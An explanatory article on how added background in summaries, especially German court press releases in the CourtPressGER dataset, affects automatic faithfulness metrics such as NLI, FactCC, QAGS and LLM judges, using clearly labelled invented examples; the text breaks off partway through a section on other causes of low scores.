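# Added context in summaries and the scoring of faithfulness

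## Press releases that say more than the document they summarise

Added context is background, explanation or framing in a summary that the source document neither states nor implies. People often add it when they summarise something for outsiders. A court's press office explains a legal term that the judges took for granted, or a journalist gives the year of an election because the original article omits it. Readers would hardly call either addition a mistake. But the usual method of measuring a summary's accuracy compares it only with the source document. That comparison can't distinguish a helpful explanation from an invented fact, because the source document contains neither.

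*CourtPressGER* (Nagl, Elganayni and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of German court rulings and their official press releases. Three annotators, one of them a licensed attorney, read releases for 14 of the rulings without knowing who or what had written them. They judged all of the courts' own releases fit to publish, or close to it, but found that 79% of them contained information that was not in the ruling. Nagl and colleagues point out that automatic consistency metrics may flag such information as an error and so lower the score of a release that is otherwise very good.

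### What a court press release is for

A constitutional court cannot itself enforce a ruling against a government that ignores it. It depends on the public knowing about the ruling and caring if politicians evade it. Meyer (2021), in *Communicating judicial decisions*, argues that this is one reason courts issue press releases. Meyer also points to open justice, the principle that courts should work in public view and explain what they decide. The releases are meant to reach journalists and, through them, the public. But newspapers picked up only 18% of the 584 releases that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court issued about its decisions between 2010 and 2018.

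The people who write the courts' press releases know the law. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Press office* page, that office writes and publishes the releases itself, and Meyer reports that its head is normally a trained judge on loan from a lower court. At the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the press spokespersons are judges of the court. A Constitutional Court release about a decision gives, in a fixed order, a summary in lay terms, the circumstances of the case and the parties' arguments, and the court's reasoning. Large parts are copied word for word from the decision, so their accuracy is not in question. Added context presumably has more room in the lay summary, where the writer has to explain the case to somebody who has never read a judgment.

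In the German dataset, the average ruling is about 10,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and the average release about 1,400. Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021), who measured the readability of Constitutional Court decisions, found that the harder a decision is to read, the more likely the court is to issue a release with it. Releases therefore tend to accompany the decisions that lay readers would struggle with, and a release that only shortened such a decision might not help them understand it.

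The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* of a case about private hire vehicles ends with a note that the summary exists to assist understanding, that it forms no part of the reasons for the decision, and that only the full judgment is authoritative. A definition added to such a summary cannot change the law, but it can still misinform, because a reader who relies on the summary has little reason to check the judgment.

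### Faithfulness, factuality and four outcomes

Faithfulness, or factual consistency, is the degree to which the source document supports the summary. Factuality is whether a statement is true of the world, whether or not the source supports it. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, recommend keeping the two apart, but some researchers take the source document as the "fact", so the two words mean the same thing in their papers.

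*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses a BBC article to show the difference between factual and faithful summaries. The article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but never mentions the year of the election. The journalist's one-sentence summary gives the year as 2016. On this point the summary is factual, because the year is correct, but not faithful, because the year isn't in the article. Such a statement is extrinsic, meaning that the source document neither supports nor contradicts it.

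Extrinsic statements may be true or false. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) distinguishes "factual" from "non-factual" hallucinations. The field usually uses "hallucination" for content that the source document does not support, but the word is misleading when that content is correct, such as an accurate date. Plainer terms are "true addition", for an extrinsic statement that reliable outside evidence confirms, and "fabrication", for one that no reliable evidence supports.

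A statement in a summary can fall into one of four cases, which can be defined using notation from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025). D is the source document, E is outside knowledge of the world, and s is a single statement in the summary. D ⊨ s means that D entails s, meaning s has to be true whenever D is. The denial of s is ¬s, and D ∪ E is the document and the outside knowledge together. The examples come from an invented judgment in which a federal court lets a tenant keep a beehive on a balcony, after a regional court had ruled for the landlord in 2022.

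| Outcome | Condition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | D ⊨ s | The tenant may keep the beehive. |
| Contradiction | D ⊨ ¬s | The regional court ruled in 2021. |
| True addition | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s | The number of beekeepers in the city has doubled in ten years. (The city's register confirms it.) |
| Fabrication | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s | The presiding judge called the case "a triumph for nature". (No record of the remark exists.) |

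A true addition is a statement that D and E together entail but D alone does not. Ding and colleagues describe an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus collects his sixth green jacket. In a model's summary, he wins the Masters Tournament six times. The article mentions the six jackets, but the reader has to know from elsewhere that the winner of the Masters receives one.

These definitions assume that D and E do not contradict each other, but courts sometimes make mistakes. If a judgment misprinted a date and the press office corrected it, the corrected date would be true but would contradict D, and a scorer would want to note the case by hand.

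Ding and colleagues also leave knowledge of language out of E, so replacing a legal word with its everyday synonym, such as "lessor" with "landlord", does not count as an addition. A sentence explaining what a court may review on an appeal on points of law does count, because it draws on knowledge of the law. Many explanations in court releases fall between these two cases, and finer label schemes exist partly to deal with them.

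Fabrication includes both statements that outside evidence refutes and statements that nobody can confirm. A press officer may know from a conversation in the corridor why the judges sat late that day, but if no reliable record exists, a sentence giving that reason counts as a fabrication even though it is true.

Older papers also use the term "intrinsic hallucination", which does not always mean a contradiction. Ji and colleagues define it as output that contradicts the source, but Maynez and colleagues include any output that combines the document's own material in an unsupported way. They imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, and a journalist who writes "President Obama". The phrase contradicts nothing in the article and counts as a true addition among the four outcomes.

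The amount of text that counts as one statement also matters. One model in the same study summarised the Goldsmith article with a sentence about the 2016 mayoral election and a Conservative MP named Zac Goldwin. The sentence adds the correct year, but there is no such MP. Anyone who labels whole sentences has to give this one a single label, so it counts as wrong despite the correct year.

### What writers add

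Most additions in press releases are of a few kinds. The examples below are invented, as is the beehive judgment they relate to.

| Kind of addition | Example |
|---|---|
| Dates and case numbers | A similar appeal, case 31/25, comes up for hearing on 4 March. |
| Definitions | An appeal on points of law tests how the lower court applied the law and leaves its findings of fact alone. |
| Procedural history | The landlord had earlier failed to obtain an emergency order against the hive. |
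| Social background | The number of beekeepers in the city has doubled in ten years. |
| Quotations | "We are relieved," the tenant's lawyer said after the ruling. |
| Evaluative framing | The ruling is a milestone for city beekeepers. |

According to Nagl and colleagues, the German courts' own press releases regularly include dates, case numbers and the social context of the case, even where the ruling lacks them. There is some evidence that added definitions help readers. *Elaborative Simplification* (2020), a study of the explanations that writers insert when they simplify a text, cites earlier findings that language learners benefit from these explanations and that unfamiliar concepts hurt comprehension.

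Most press releases about medical research include quotations. Of the 70 releases on clinical trials in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, 58 quoted an author or editor of the article. In the Dutch sample of *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, 82.9% of releases quoted an author of the study and only 15.5% quoted nobody. A researcher's remark to a press officer will normally be missing from the paper. Some of the clinical-trial releases also quoted the article itself, and those words are supported. Checking a quotation means checking both that the person said it and that it is true.

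Evaluative framing often appears in quotations. In 30 of those 58 clinical-trial releases, the speaker presented the results with emphasis, for instance by saying the work "paves the way for further study". A scorer can't confirm or refute a phrase like that, or the word "milestone", with a reference work, so this kind of addition fits the four outcomes worst.

Researchers have not agreed on whether a summary should contain information that is not in its source. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus in 2020, but argued for accepting additions that improve a summary and are factual given the document and background knowledge. They observed that a good sports report draws on an understanding of the game. Ji and colleagues say the field has very little tolerance for unsupported content in summaries, and much of the caution arises because nobody can verify an addition from the source alone.

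The strict approach, source-only scoring, accepts only the source document as evidence. It is also practical, because the scorer doesn't have to search for outside evidence or argue about which evidence to trust. It is still in use. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prompts an LLM judge (a large language model that rates or labels summaries) to mark a sentence as unfaithful if it introduces any information absent from the source, and also whenever the judge is in doubt.

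### One number for error and for help

Under source-only scoring, a summary loses marks for true additions as well as for contradictions and fabrications. A reader who sees only a low score therefore cannot tell whether the writer made mistakes or added useful explanations. This is what Nagl and colleagues mean when they warn that contextual information in court releases can "confound" factual consistency metrics.

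*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) argues that people more often add context on purpose, while language models more often add fabrications. In the paper's one dataset of lay science summaries, the human versions scored below the average of five models when checked only against the source, and recovered once the check drew on outside knowledge. Penalising added context would matter less if all writers added it equally, because every score would fall by about the same amount and the ranking would not change. If the paper is right, the penalty most distorts comparisons between human and machine writers.

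Suppose two press officers each write a ten-sentence release about the beehive judgment, with one claim per sentence. The judgment supports six of the sentences in Release A. The other four explain what an appeal on points of law is, mention the failed emergency order, give the growth in the number of beekeepers in the city and announce the hearing of the similar appeal. Reliable records confirm all four. The judgment supports eight of the sentences in Release B. The ninth dates the regional court's ruling to 2021 instead of 2022, and the tenth is the remark about "a triumph for nature", which the press officer made up.

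| Sentences (invented example) | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 6 | 8 |
| True additions | 4 | 0 |
| Contradictions | 0 | 1 |
| Fabrications | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

A newspaper could copy Release A without printing anything false, but if it copied Release B, it would misdate a ruling and attribute to a judge something the judge did not say.

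## How automatic metrics score a statement that is missing from the source

The simplest source-only score is the share of a summary's sentences that the source document supports. Release A scores 0.6 and Release B scores 0.8, although Release A is the one without errors.

Sorting thousands of sentences by hand takes too long, so researchers have built automatic metrics that estimate how well a source supports a sentence. The metrics work differently, and some penalize additions more than others. One of the true additions in Release A can serve as a test case for all of them: "The number of beekeepers in the city has doubled in ten years."

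### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The third case is called "neutral". An NLI model assigns a probability to each case, and the three probabilities add up to one. To score a summary, a metric uses the source document as the premise and each summary sentence as a separate hypothesis.

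With invented but typical numbers, three sentences from the two releases might come out like this:

| Sentence | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant may keep the beehive. | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The number of beekeepers in the city has doubled in ten years. | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| The regional court ruled in 2021. | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

The model distinguishes the addition from the wrong date, but the metric loses this distinction because it keeps only the entailment column, where both sentences score 0.02. If the metric counts a sentence as supported only when entailment exceeds 0.5, both sentences count as zero, and the releases again score 0.6 and 0.8.

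A scorer who still has all three probabilities can partly correct this by checking which sentences were neutral. That won't separate true additions from fabrications, because the made-up remark about "a triumph for nature" is also neutral.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, removed the neutral examples from an NLI dataset and a fact-checking dataset before training a comparison model on each. A model trained that way has seen no neutral examples in training and has to treat the beekeeper sentence as either entailed or contradicted. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of many hallucination detectors and benchmarks, keeps the third category, so a statement may be supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to the available evidence.

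### Trial summaries for doctors, patients and payers

If NLI metrics penalise explanation, they should score summaries for patients lower than summaries for doctors, who need less explained. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) comes close to testing this. Williams had three language models summarise 200 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov for healthcare providers, patients and payers, who decide which treatments to cover. This produced 1,800 summaries. A small NLI model then compared each sentence with the trial's registry record.

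The mean entailment probability was 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.251 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the record gave most sentences little support. Williams reports the means by model and uses human ratings to compare audiences. One annotator rated 51 outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The ratings were similar for all three audiences. Patient summaries tended to score slightly lower on "Unsupported Claims", the aspect that would reflect added context, but 51 outputs across three audiences are too few to draw a firm conclusion from such a small difference.

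Lay explanation is also an unlikely cause, because Williams told the models, for every audience, to use only the information in the trial record. A patient summary that explained what a placebo is would have broken this instruction. Williams suggests, plausibly, that plain language requires more paraphrase and inference, but did not test this. Isolating the effect of explanation would require generating a second set of patient summaries with prompts that allow explanation and comparing the two sets.

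The study also gives a reason to be wary of the NLI score. Mean entailment correlated modestly with the overall human rating (r = 0.30) and almost not at all with the rating for unsupported claims (r = −0.06), which were the most serious problem the annotator found (mean rating 1.55). Williams's explanation is that a plausible claim gets a normal entailment score if it does not contradict the record. But such a claim is neutral, so a good NLI model should give it an entailment score near zero. Perhaps the small model failed to recognise support even where it existed, in which case nearly everything would score low, whether or not the source supported it. On either explanation, a low score in this study is poor evidence that a summary contained additions.

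Williams then gave the models related research abstracts as background, again telling them not to add anything that was not in the trial record. Mean entailment rose by only 0.0125. The NLI model still compared the summaries with the trial record alone, so copying a correct fact from an abstract would have lowered a summary's score.

### FactCC and its altered sentences

Kryściński and colleagues wanted a classifier made for summaries, but had no large set of labelled summaries to train it on. They produced the training examples for their metric, FactCC, by altering sentences from news articles:

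1. Pick a random sentence from an article and label it correct.
2. Translate the sentence into another language and back again. This changes the wording but should keep the meaning, so the new version is also correct.
3. Damage these sentences by negating a verb, swapping a pronoun, or replacing a name or number with a different one from the same article. Label the results incorrect.
4. Duplicate or delete random words in some examples, so that the classifier learns to tolerate clumsy machine-written text.

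This produced just over a million examples, about half of them incorrect. Kryściński and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to label a single claim as "consistent" or "inconsistent" with a given article.

Suppose the beehive judgment contains the sentence "The regional court ruled for the landlord in 2022" and also mentions that the tenant bought the hive in 2021. A number swap could turn the first sentence into "The regional court ruled for the landlord in 2021", which is almost exactly the error in Release B. None of the steps could produce the beekeeper sentence, because every training claim starts as a sentence from the article, and the replacement names and numbers come from the article too. FactCC therefore learns to recognise altered copies of article sentences, not added statements like the beekeeper sentence.

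FactCC has to label an added statement either "consistent" or "inconsistent". Kryściński and colleagues define a consistent summary as one that contains only statements the source document entails, so a true addition should be labelled "inconsistent", just as a wrong year should. It is harder to predict which label FactCC would give. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which stay close to the article's wording, its accuracy was 72.65%, where guessing would give 50%. On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, it fell to 54.11%. Kryściński and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of training examples that paraphrase several sentences at once. XSum summaries also often include facts that are missing from the article, so the lack of additions in the training data may have contributed too, although the paper does not test that.

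A second version of the classifier, FactCCX, also highlights the passage in the article that bears on the claim. People who checked claims with these highlights worked 21% faster. When a summary adds a true statement that is missing from the source, there is no passage to highlight, so FactCCX would direct the checker to an irrelevant part of the judgment, or the checker would have to notice that nothing relevant was there.

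### Questions with no answer in the source

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, took another approach. Their metric, QAGS, rests on the idea that if a summary is consistent with its source, the same question should get a similar answer from both. It works as follows:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and a language model writes questions to which these could be the answers.
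2. A second model tries to answer the questions from the summary. QAGS discards any it cannot answer and keeps the 20 most probable of the rest.
3. The second model answers the same questions from the source document.
4. QAGS compares each pair of answers by the words they share, and averages the results.

The comparison in the last step is called token F1. If a is the answer from the source document and b the answer from the summary, then

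F1(a, b) = 2 × (number of shared words) / (words in a + words in b).

In one of the paper's examples, the article dates an attack to "Friday" and the summary to "Friday afternoon". The answers share one word out of three in total, so F1 is 2/3. With K questions, the final score is

QAGS = (1/K) × [F1(a₁, b₁) + … + F1(a_K, b_K)].

The first model might generate the question "What has doubled in ten years?" from the beekeeper sentence. The summary contains the answer, "the number of beekeepers", but the judgment does not. An empty answer shares no words with the summary's answer, so the question scores zero. With 20 questions, each one that has no answer in the judgment lowers the average by up to 0.05.

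Wang and colleagues illustrate the metric with a rugby league report and a summary that garbles it. One question is who scored a first try of the season. The answer is Joel Moon in the article but Kevin Sinfield in the summary, so the score is zero. Another question is who was sent to "Leeds Rhino" for the first time. The summary's answer is Ryan Hall, but the article has no answer because Hall was sent to the sin bin, so the score is again zero. A third question, about the length of the team's unbeaten run, scores one because the answer in both texts is six matches. The average is 1/3, which doesn't show that one zero came from a wrong name and the other from a missing answer. The individual questions and answers do show this, so they are worth keeping.

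QAGS can even penalize an addition more than an error. Suppose it generates two questions for each sentence in the invented releases, and that every question about a supported sentence scores one. Release A has 12 such questions and 8 that cannot be answered from the judgment and score zero, so it gets 12/20, or 0.6. Release B has 16 questions about supported sentences, two about the made-up quotation, which score zero, and two about the misdated ruling. "When did the regional court rule?" gets different answers from the two texts and scores zero, while "Which court ruled for the landlord?" gets the same answer and scores one. Release B therefore gets 17/20, or 0.85. Release A scores lower because every question about a sentence on a new subject scores zero, while the wrong date changes the answer to only one question.

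Summaries lose more QAGS points to wrong answers from the question-answering model than to questions that are unanswerable from the article. Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions about XSum summaries by hand. They found that 8.25% could not be answered from the article, usually because the summary contained a hallucinated fact. In 32.5% of cases, the article may well have contained the answer but the model got it wrong. In another 8%, both answers were correct but worded so differently that F1 did not count them as a match. A low QAGS score might therefore reflect additions in the summary or errors by the question-answering model.

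XSum poses a further problem because its creators used the first sentence of each BBC article as the summary and the rest as the source, so details such as a person's first name often appear only in the summary. This made scoring harder for both the human annotators and QAGS. Wang and colleagues therefore put the first sentence back at the top of each article before scoring the machine summaries, which made its details part of the source. Even so, the correlation between QAGS and human judgments was only 0.17 on XSum, against 0.55 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. The same fix does not work for scoring a court's own press release, because the release was never part of the ruling and adding it to the source would make every statement in it count as supported.

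### Matching names

Some checks do without any model of meaning and simply look up names. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, use software to find the named entities in a summary, such as people, places and organisations, and then calculate

precision-source = (named entities in the summary that also occur in the source) / (all named entities in the summary).

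The beekeeper sentence contains no names, so it doesn't lower the score. Nan and colleagues also leave out dates, times and numerals, because people write these in too many ways to match reliably. Release A could therefore get a perfect score with all four of its additions, but so could Release B, since its wrong year is a date and its invented quotation comes from an unnamed judge.

Suppose the press officer writes "in Leipzig" instead of "in the city", and the judgment never names the city. If the release contains five names and the judgment has the other four, the score drops to 0.8. The release scores lower for naming the city, even though the fact is the same and still true, and the reader learns slightly more.

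The matching rule is lenient in other respects. It accepts a name if any part of it, apart from words like "the", occurs in the source, so that "Barack Obama" can match "Obama". The non-existent MP "Zac Goldwin", from the machine summary of the Goldsmith article, would pass because "Zac" occurs in the source.

When Nan and colleagues applied the formula to summaries written by people, the results depended heavily on the dataset:

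| Human-written summaries (test set) | Precision-source |
|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 96.6% |
| Newsroom | 90.5% |
| XSum | 79.3% |

About a fifth of the names in the BBC journalists' sentences had no match in the source, largely because XSum separates each article from its first sentence. Nan and colleagues acknowledge this but still describe the unmatched names as hallucinations. They removed sentences containing them from the training data, which eliminated about a third of the XSum examples. A model trained on the remaining examples scored 98.2% on precision-source, up from 93.6%.

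Some of the names that disappeared did not belong in the summaries. For example, one model had compared coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with people in the UK, which the source article never mentions. But the filter removes correct names added by journalists just as readily, so the model learns to avoid both correct and incorrect additions.

### What a judge's instructions allow

How an LLM judge scores an addition depends largely on its prompt. The beekeeper sentence fails under the strict prompt in *Averaging Bias*. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10 and reserves 0 for a "clear contradiction, fabrication, or unsupported claim", which puts a true addition at the same end of the scale as an error. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) is stricter still. Its judge checks facts that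 a model has extracted from a wiki page, and the prompt classes a fact as hallucinated if it is true only on the basis of outside knowledge. Under that rule, evidence from the city's register would not change how the judge classifies the beekeeper sentence.

*Play Favorites* (2025) allows the model under evaluation to use its own knowledge, even if nobody can verify it, unless the task requires it to stick to the text. The prompt's example of such a task is summarisation. The beekeeper sentence could therefore pass in an answer to a general question about urban beekeeping and fail in a press release.

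*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) takes the opposite approach for question answering. Under its judge prompt, correct details do not count as hallucinations merely because the reference answer lacks them. A judge that applied this rule perfectly to the two releases would deduct nothing from Release A and would deduct points from Release B for both of its errors. But the judge has to determine which details are correct. A language model can probably check an explanation of what an appeal on points of law is, but it is much less likely to be able to check how many beekeepers a particular city has, or whether a court judge really called a case "a triumph for nature".

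Two papers can both report "faithfulness" scores from an LLM judge even though the scores measure nearly opposite things, so readers need to read the prompts before comparing them.

### Better detectors and true additions

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) compared several kinds of metric on the same sentences, including AlignScore and MiniCheck, two models trained specifically to check claims against a text. The results are AUC values, the probability that a metric ranks a randomly chosen unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5.

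| Metric | RAGTruth (summaries and answers based on supplied text) | TofuEval (meeting summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| NLI, passage by passage | 0.721 | 0.727 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 |
| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.881 |

On both, the LLM judge was best at finding sentences that the source does not support. The beekeeper sentence is one of those, so a metric that improves on this test will penalise true additions more reliably.

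Bouke's own detector compares the probability a language model assigns to a sentence with and without the source document. Removing the source usually makes a supported sentence much less probable but has little effect on an unsupported one. RAGTruth labels "baseless" information, which is absent from the source, separately from information that conflicts with the source. A version of the detector that also used some simpler features reached an AUC of 0.770 for baseless information and 0.777 for conflicts. It detects both about equally well, but its score does not show which one it has found. Bouke warns that using such a detector as a silent filter can suppress correct statements, and recommends showing the flagged sentences to a person.

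Bouke cut each source off at 1,800 tokens, which made little difference on these two benchmarks. But the average German ruling is about six times that length. If a scorer cut rulings off at the same point, summary sentences that rely on later pages would look like additions even though the ruling supports them.

Some metrics look up evidence outside the source. On summaries made up entirely of added explanations, the one in *PlainQAFact* (2025) beat a simple LLM judge by 16.3 points of AUC.

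### When a judge draws on its own knowledge

Even with a strict prompt, an LLM judge may not confine itself to the source document. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model by current standards. They used a dataset that takes claims from Wikipedia, makes a false version of each by substitution, and rewrites the article so that it fits the false claim. That gives four combinations:

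| Source document | Supported summary | Unsupported summary |
|---|---|---|
| Original article | True claim | False claim |
| Altered article | False claim | True claim |

A judge that relied only on the source would do equally well with the original and altered articles. With the original article, GPT-4o-mini rated the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases. With the altered article, where the unsupported summary was the true one, the rate rose to 3.1%. The average gap between its ratings of supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed (p < 0.001). Its ratings therefore depended on more than the source, but in this test that seldom reversed a ranking.

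Later work on question answering found much larger effects in some models. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, such as a different goalkeeper, and repeated the test. A judge that follows the reference should now accept the wrong answer and reject the right one. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, which is about chance. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and it never dropped by more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

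Lee and colleagues have good evidence that the judges' own knowledge causes the loss of accuracy. When the replacement was the answer the judge would have given, the loss almost vanished. They are pessimistic about remedies, since neither larger models nor more detailed instructions solved the problem. Their figures for GPT-5 and Qwen-3-30B look more encouraging. On one dataset, the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost 28.9 points, while the version that reasons before it answers lost 7.2.

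A comparison with human raters points to a smaller bias in a current model. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some of the facts were true, some had names or dates swapped, and some were fictional. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge Kimi K3 rated the sentences 0.35 points higher than people did when the input facts were true, but only 0.16 points higher when they had been altered. Simple recognition of true facts can hardly explain this difference, because Kimi K3 labelled 44% of the sentences based on true facts as counterfactual when asked to classify them.

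The scores also depended on the judge. On the same outputs, sentences based on altered facts scored 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones when Kimi K3 was the judge, and 0.18 points lower when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview was. Human ratings agreed more closely with Kimi K3's. Someone using only DeepSeek would have attributed to the writing models a difference that came mostly from the judge.

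In all three studies, the true statements that a judge might wrongly accept contradict an altered source. For example, one of the writing models in the Czech study was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote 1620, which is correct. The beekeeper sentence doesn't contradict its source, so these results don't show how often a strict judge would accept it. If judges do accept some additions, they will probably accept facts that are common in their training data more often than others. The definition of an appeal on points of law would then be more likely to be accepted than the beekeeper figure.

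## Testing whether added context is what lowers a score: German court press releases

A source-only metric should give true additions low scores, but a low score can have other causes. Nagl and colleagues suspected that added context was affecting the scores in their study of German court press releases. Their published results allow only a partial check, but anyone with the dataset could test this properly.

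### Ten systems and fourteen rulings

*CourtPressGER* contains 6,432 rulings that six of Germany's highest courts issued between 1995 and 2023, each paired with its official press release. Nagl and colleagues set aside 1,045 of these pairs for testing. They split the data by date because press offices change staff over the years, and a random split would have let a model learn the habits of the people who wrote the test releases.

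Six language models then wrote releases from the rulings. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were the large ones, and the other four had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. None is a current model. GPT-4o, Llama 70B and Mistral 7B ran in two conditions. In the "full" condition they read the whole ruling. In the "hierarchical" condition they summarised it in chunks, merged the summaries step by step, and wrote the release from the final summary. The other three small models ran only in the hierarchical condition. The researchers also trained a second version of one of these, Teuken 7B, on the courts' own releases, which brought the total to ten systems.

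For 14 of the rulings, the three annotators ranked eleven releases, ten by the systems and one by the court, from 1 (best) to 11. They also recorded whether each release contained information absent from the ruling and whether it was close to publishable. The table shows their judgments alongside the automatic scores, which are averaged over the benchmark. QAGS and FactCC run from 0 to 1, and the LLM judge's total runs from 1 to 10.

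| Release written by | Mean rank | Absent information (of 14) | Publishable (of 14) | QAGS | FactCC | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court | 1.5 | 11 | 14 | none given | none given | none given |
| GPT-4o, full | 4.0 | 9 | 10 | 0.278 | 0.499 | 7.98 |
| Llama 70B, full | 4.1 | 10 | 8 | 0.290 | 0.508 | 7.70 |
| GPT-4o, hierarchical | 4.5 | 8 | 11 | 0.264 | 0.492 | 7.84 |
| Llama 70B, hierarchical | 4.7 | 10 | 8 | 0.286 | 0.499 | 7.08 |
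| Mistral 7B, full | 5.9 | 10 | 3 | 0.325 | 0.502 | 6.33 |
| Llama 8B, hierarchical | 6.4 | 10 | 3 | 0.229 | 0.508 | 5.27 |
| EuroLLM 9B, hierarchical | 7.1 | 11 | 3 | 0.188 | 0.507 | 5.21 |
| Mistral 7B, hierarchical | 7.7 | 14 | 2 | 0.239 | 0.512 | 5.01 |
| Teuken 7B, trained on releases | 9.9 | 13 | 1 | 0.120 | 0.489 | 3.15 |
| Teuken 7B | 10.2 | 10 | 0 | 0.161 | 0.505 | 3.14 |

The paper also prints a second set of mean ranks, which disagrees with the set in the table. The table's set is safer to use. Its eleven mean ranks add up to 66, as they must. The other set would leave the courts' releases with a mean rank of about 4.9, although Nagl and colleagues write that the annotators consistently ranked them highest.

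### What the 79% counts

The rate of absent information was 79% for the courts (11 of 14 releases) and 64% for GPT-4o on full rulings (9 of 14). A difference of two releases is too small to show that courts add more context than GPT-4o does.

The rate also doesn't measure whether the information was true. The annotators recorded correct and invented dates in the same way, and Nagl and colleagues say that the category covers both hallucinations and correct background. EuroLLM has exactly the same rate as the courts, yet only three of its 14 releases were close to publishable. Most of the true additions may be the courts' and most of the fabrications EuroLLM's, but the rates would be the same if the reverse were true.

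Length matters too, because a longer text has more chances to contain at least one addition. By the paper's length ratio, GPT-4o's releases on full rulings were a little under half as long as the courts'. If additions occurred independently and equally often per sentence in both, and 64% of the shorter texts contained at least one, then about 90% of texts 2.2 times as long would contain one. The courts' actual rate was 79%, so they may have added less per sentence than GPT-4o, though fourteen rulings are too few to settle this.

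Every rate and mean rank is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests that each release received a single verdict. The paper gives no figure for agreement between the annotators, so it is hard to know how many of these verdicts another reader would share.

### Do the scores behave as the claim predicts?

Nagl and colleagues say that additions may lower the scores, but they never measure the effect. The courts' own releases are the obvious place to look for it, because they were the best releases in the study and most of them contained additions. However, the tables give no QAGS or FactCC scores for them.

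FactCC isn't useful for testing the systems' releases either. Its averages all lie between 0.49 and 0.51, and Teuken, which produced no publishable release in 14 attempts, scores slightly higher than GPT-4o. FactCC's ranking of the ten systems is almost unrelated to the annotators' ranking (the rank correlation is about −0.1, with agreement counted as positive). Since FactCC doesn't distinguish good releases from very bad ones, it is unlikely to detect a few added dates.

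QAGS scores do vary, and they agree with the annotators fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.77. The largest disagreement is over Mistral on full rulings, which ranks first among the systems on QAGS but fifth with the annotators. Added context is a poor explanation for this. Ten of Mistral's releases and nine of GPT-4o's contained information absent from the source, so a penalty on additions should have favoured GPT-4o, if anything.

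Comparing systems by their rate of absent information gives mixed results. Mistral added information in all 14 releases when it worked hierarchically and in ten when it read the full ruling. Its QAGS score was lower when it worked hierarchically (0.239 against 0.325), which is consistent with the claim that added context lowers scores. GPT-4o's hierarchical releases had additions slightly less often but still scored slightly lower. Five systems have the same rate, ten of 14, yet their QAGS scores run from 0.161 to 0.325, which is most of the range in the table. The results are mixed partly because the rate is coarse, so a release with one added case number counts the same as one with ten added sentences.

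A model trained on court releases sees many facts that are not in the rulings, and it may learn to add such facts even when it has to make them up. After training, 13 of the releases written by the older version of Teuken contained information absent from the ruling, up from ten, and its QAGS score fell from 0.161 to 0.120. But when Nagl and colleagues repeated the training with a newer version, QAGS rose from 0.164 to 0.186. They could not repeat the human evaluation for that version, so nobody knows whether its additions also increased.

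### Other reasons for a low score

All the QAGS scores are low (the highest is 0.325), even for releases that the annotators liked. Added context might explain some of this, but there are at least four other possible causes.

Language is one possible reason for the low scores. Researchers developed and validated both metrics on English text. Nagl and colleagues warn that the metrics may handle German compound words, grammatical cases and legal vocabulary badly, and that low scores may reflect this instead of factual errors. If so, both supported sentences and added context would lose points.

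The small number of questions is another limitation. The original QAGS keeps 20 questions per summary, but here the average was just under five, for releases that typically ran to several hundred tokens, so each question is worth about 0.2. Whether an addition lowers a release's score depends on whether one of those few questions happens to concern it. This chance variation should average out over hundreds of releases, provided the questions are spread evenly through the text, but the score for a single release is close to useless.

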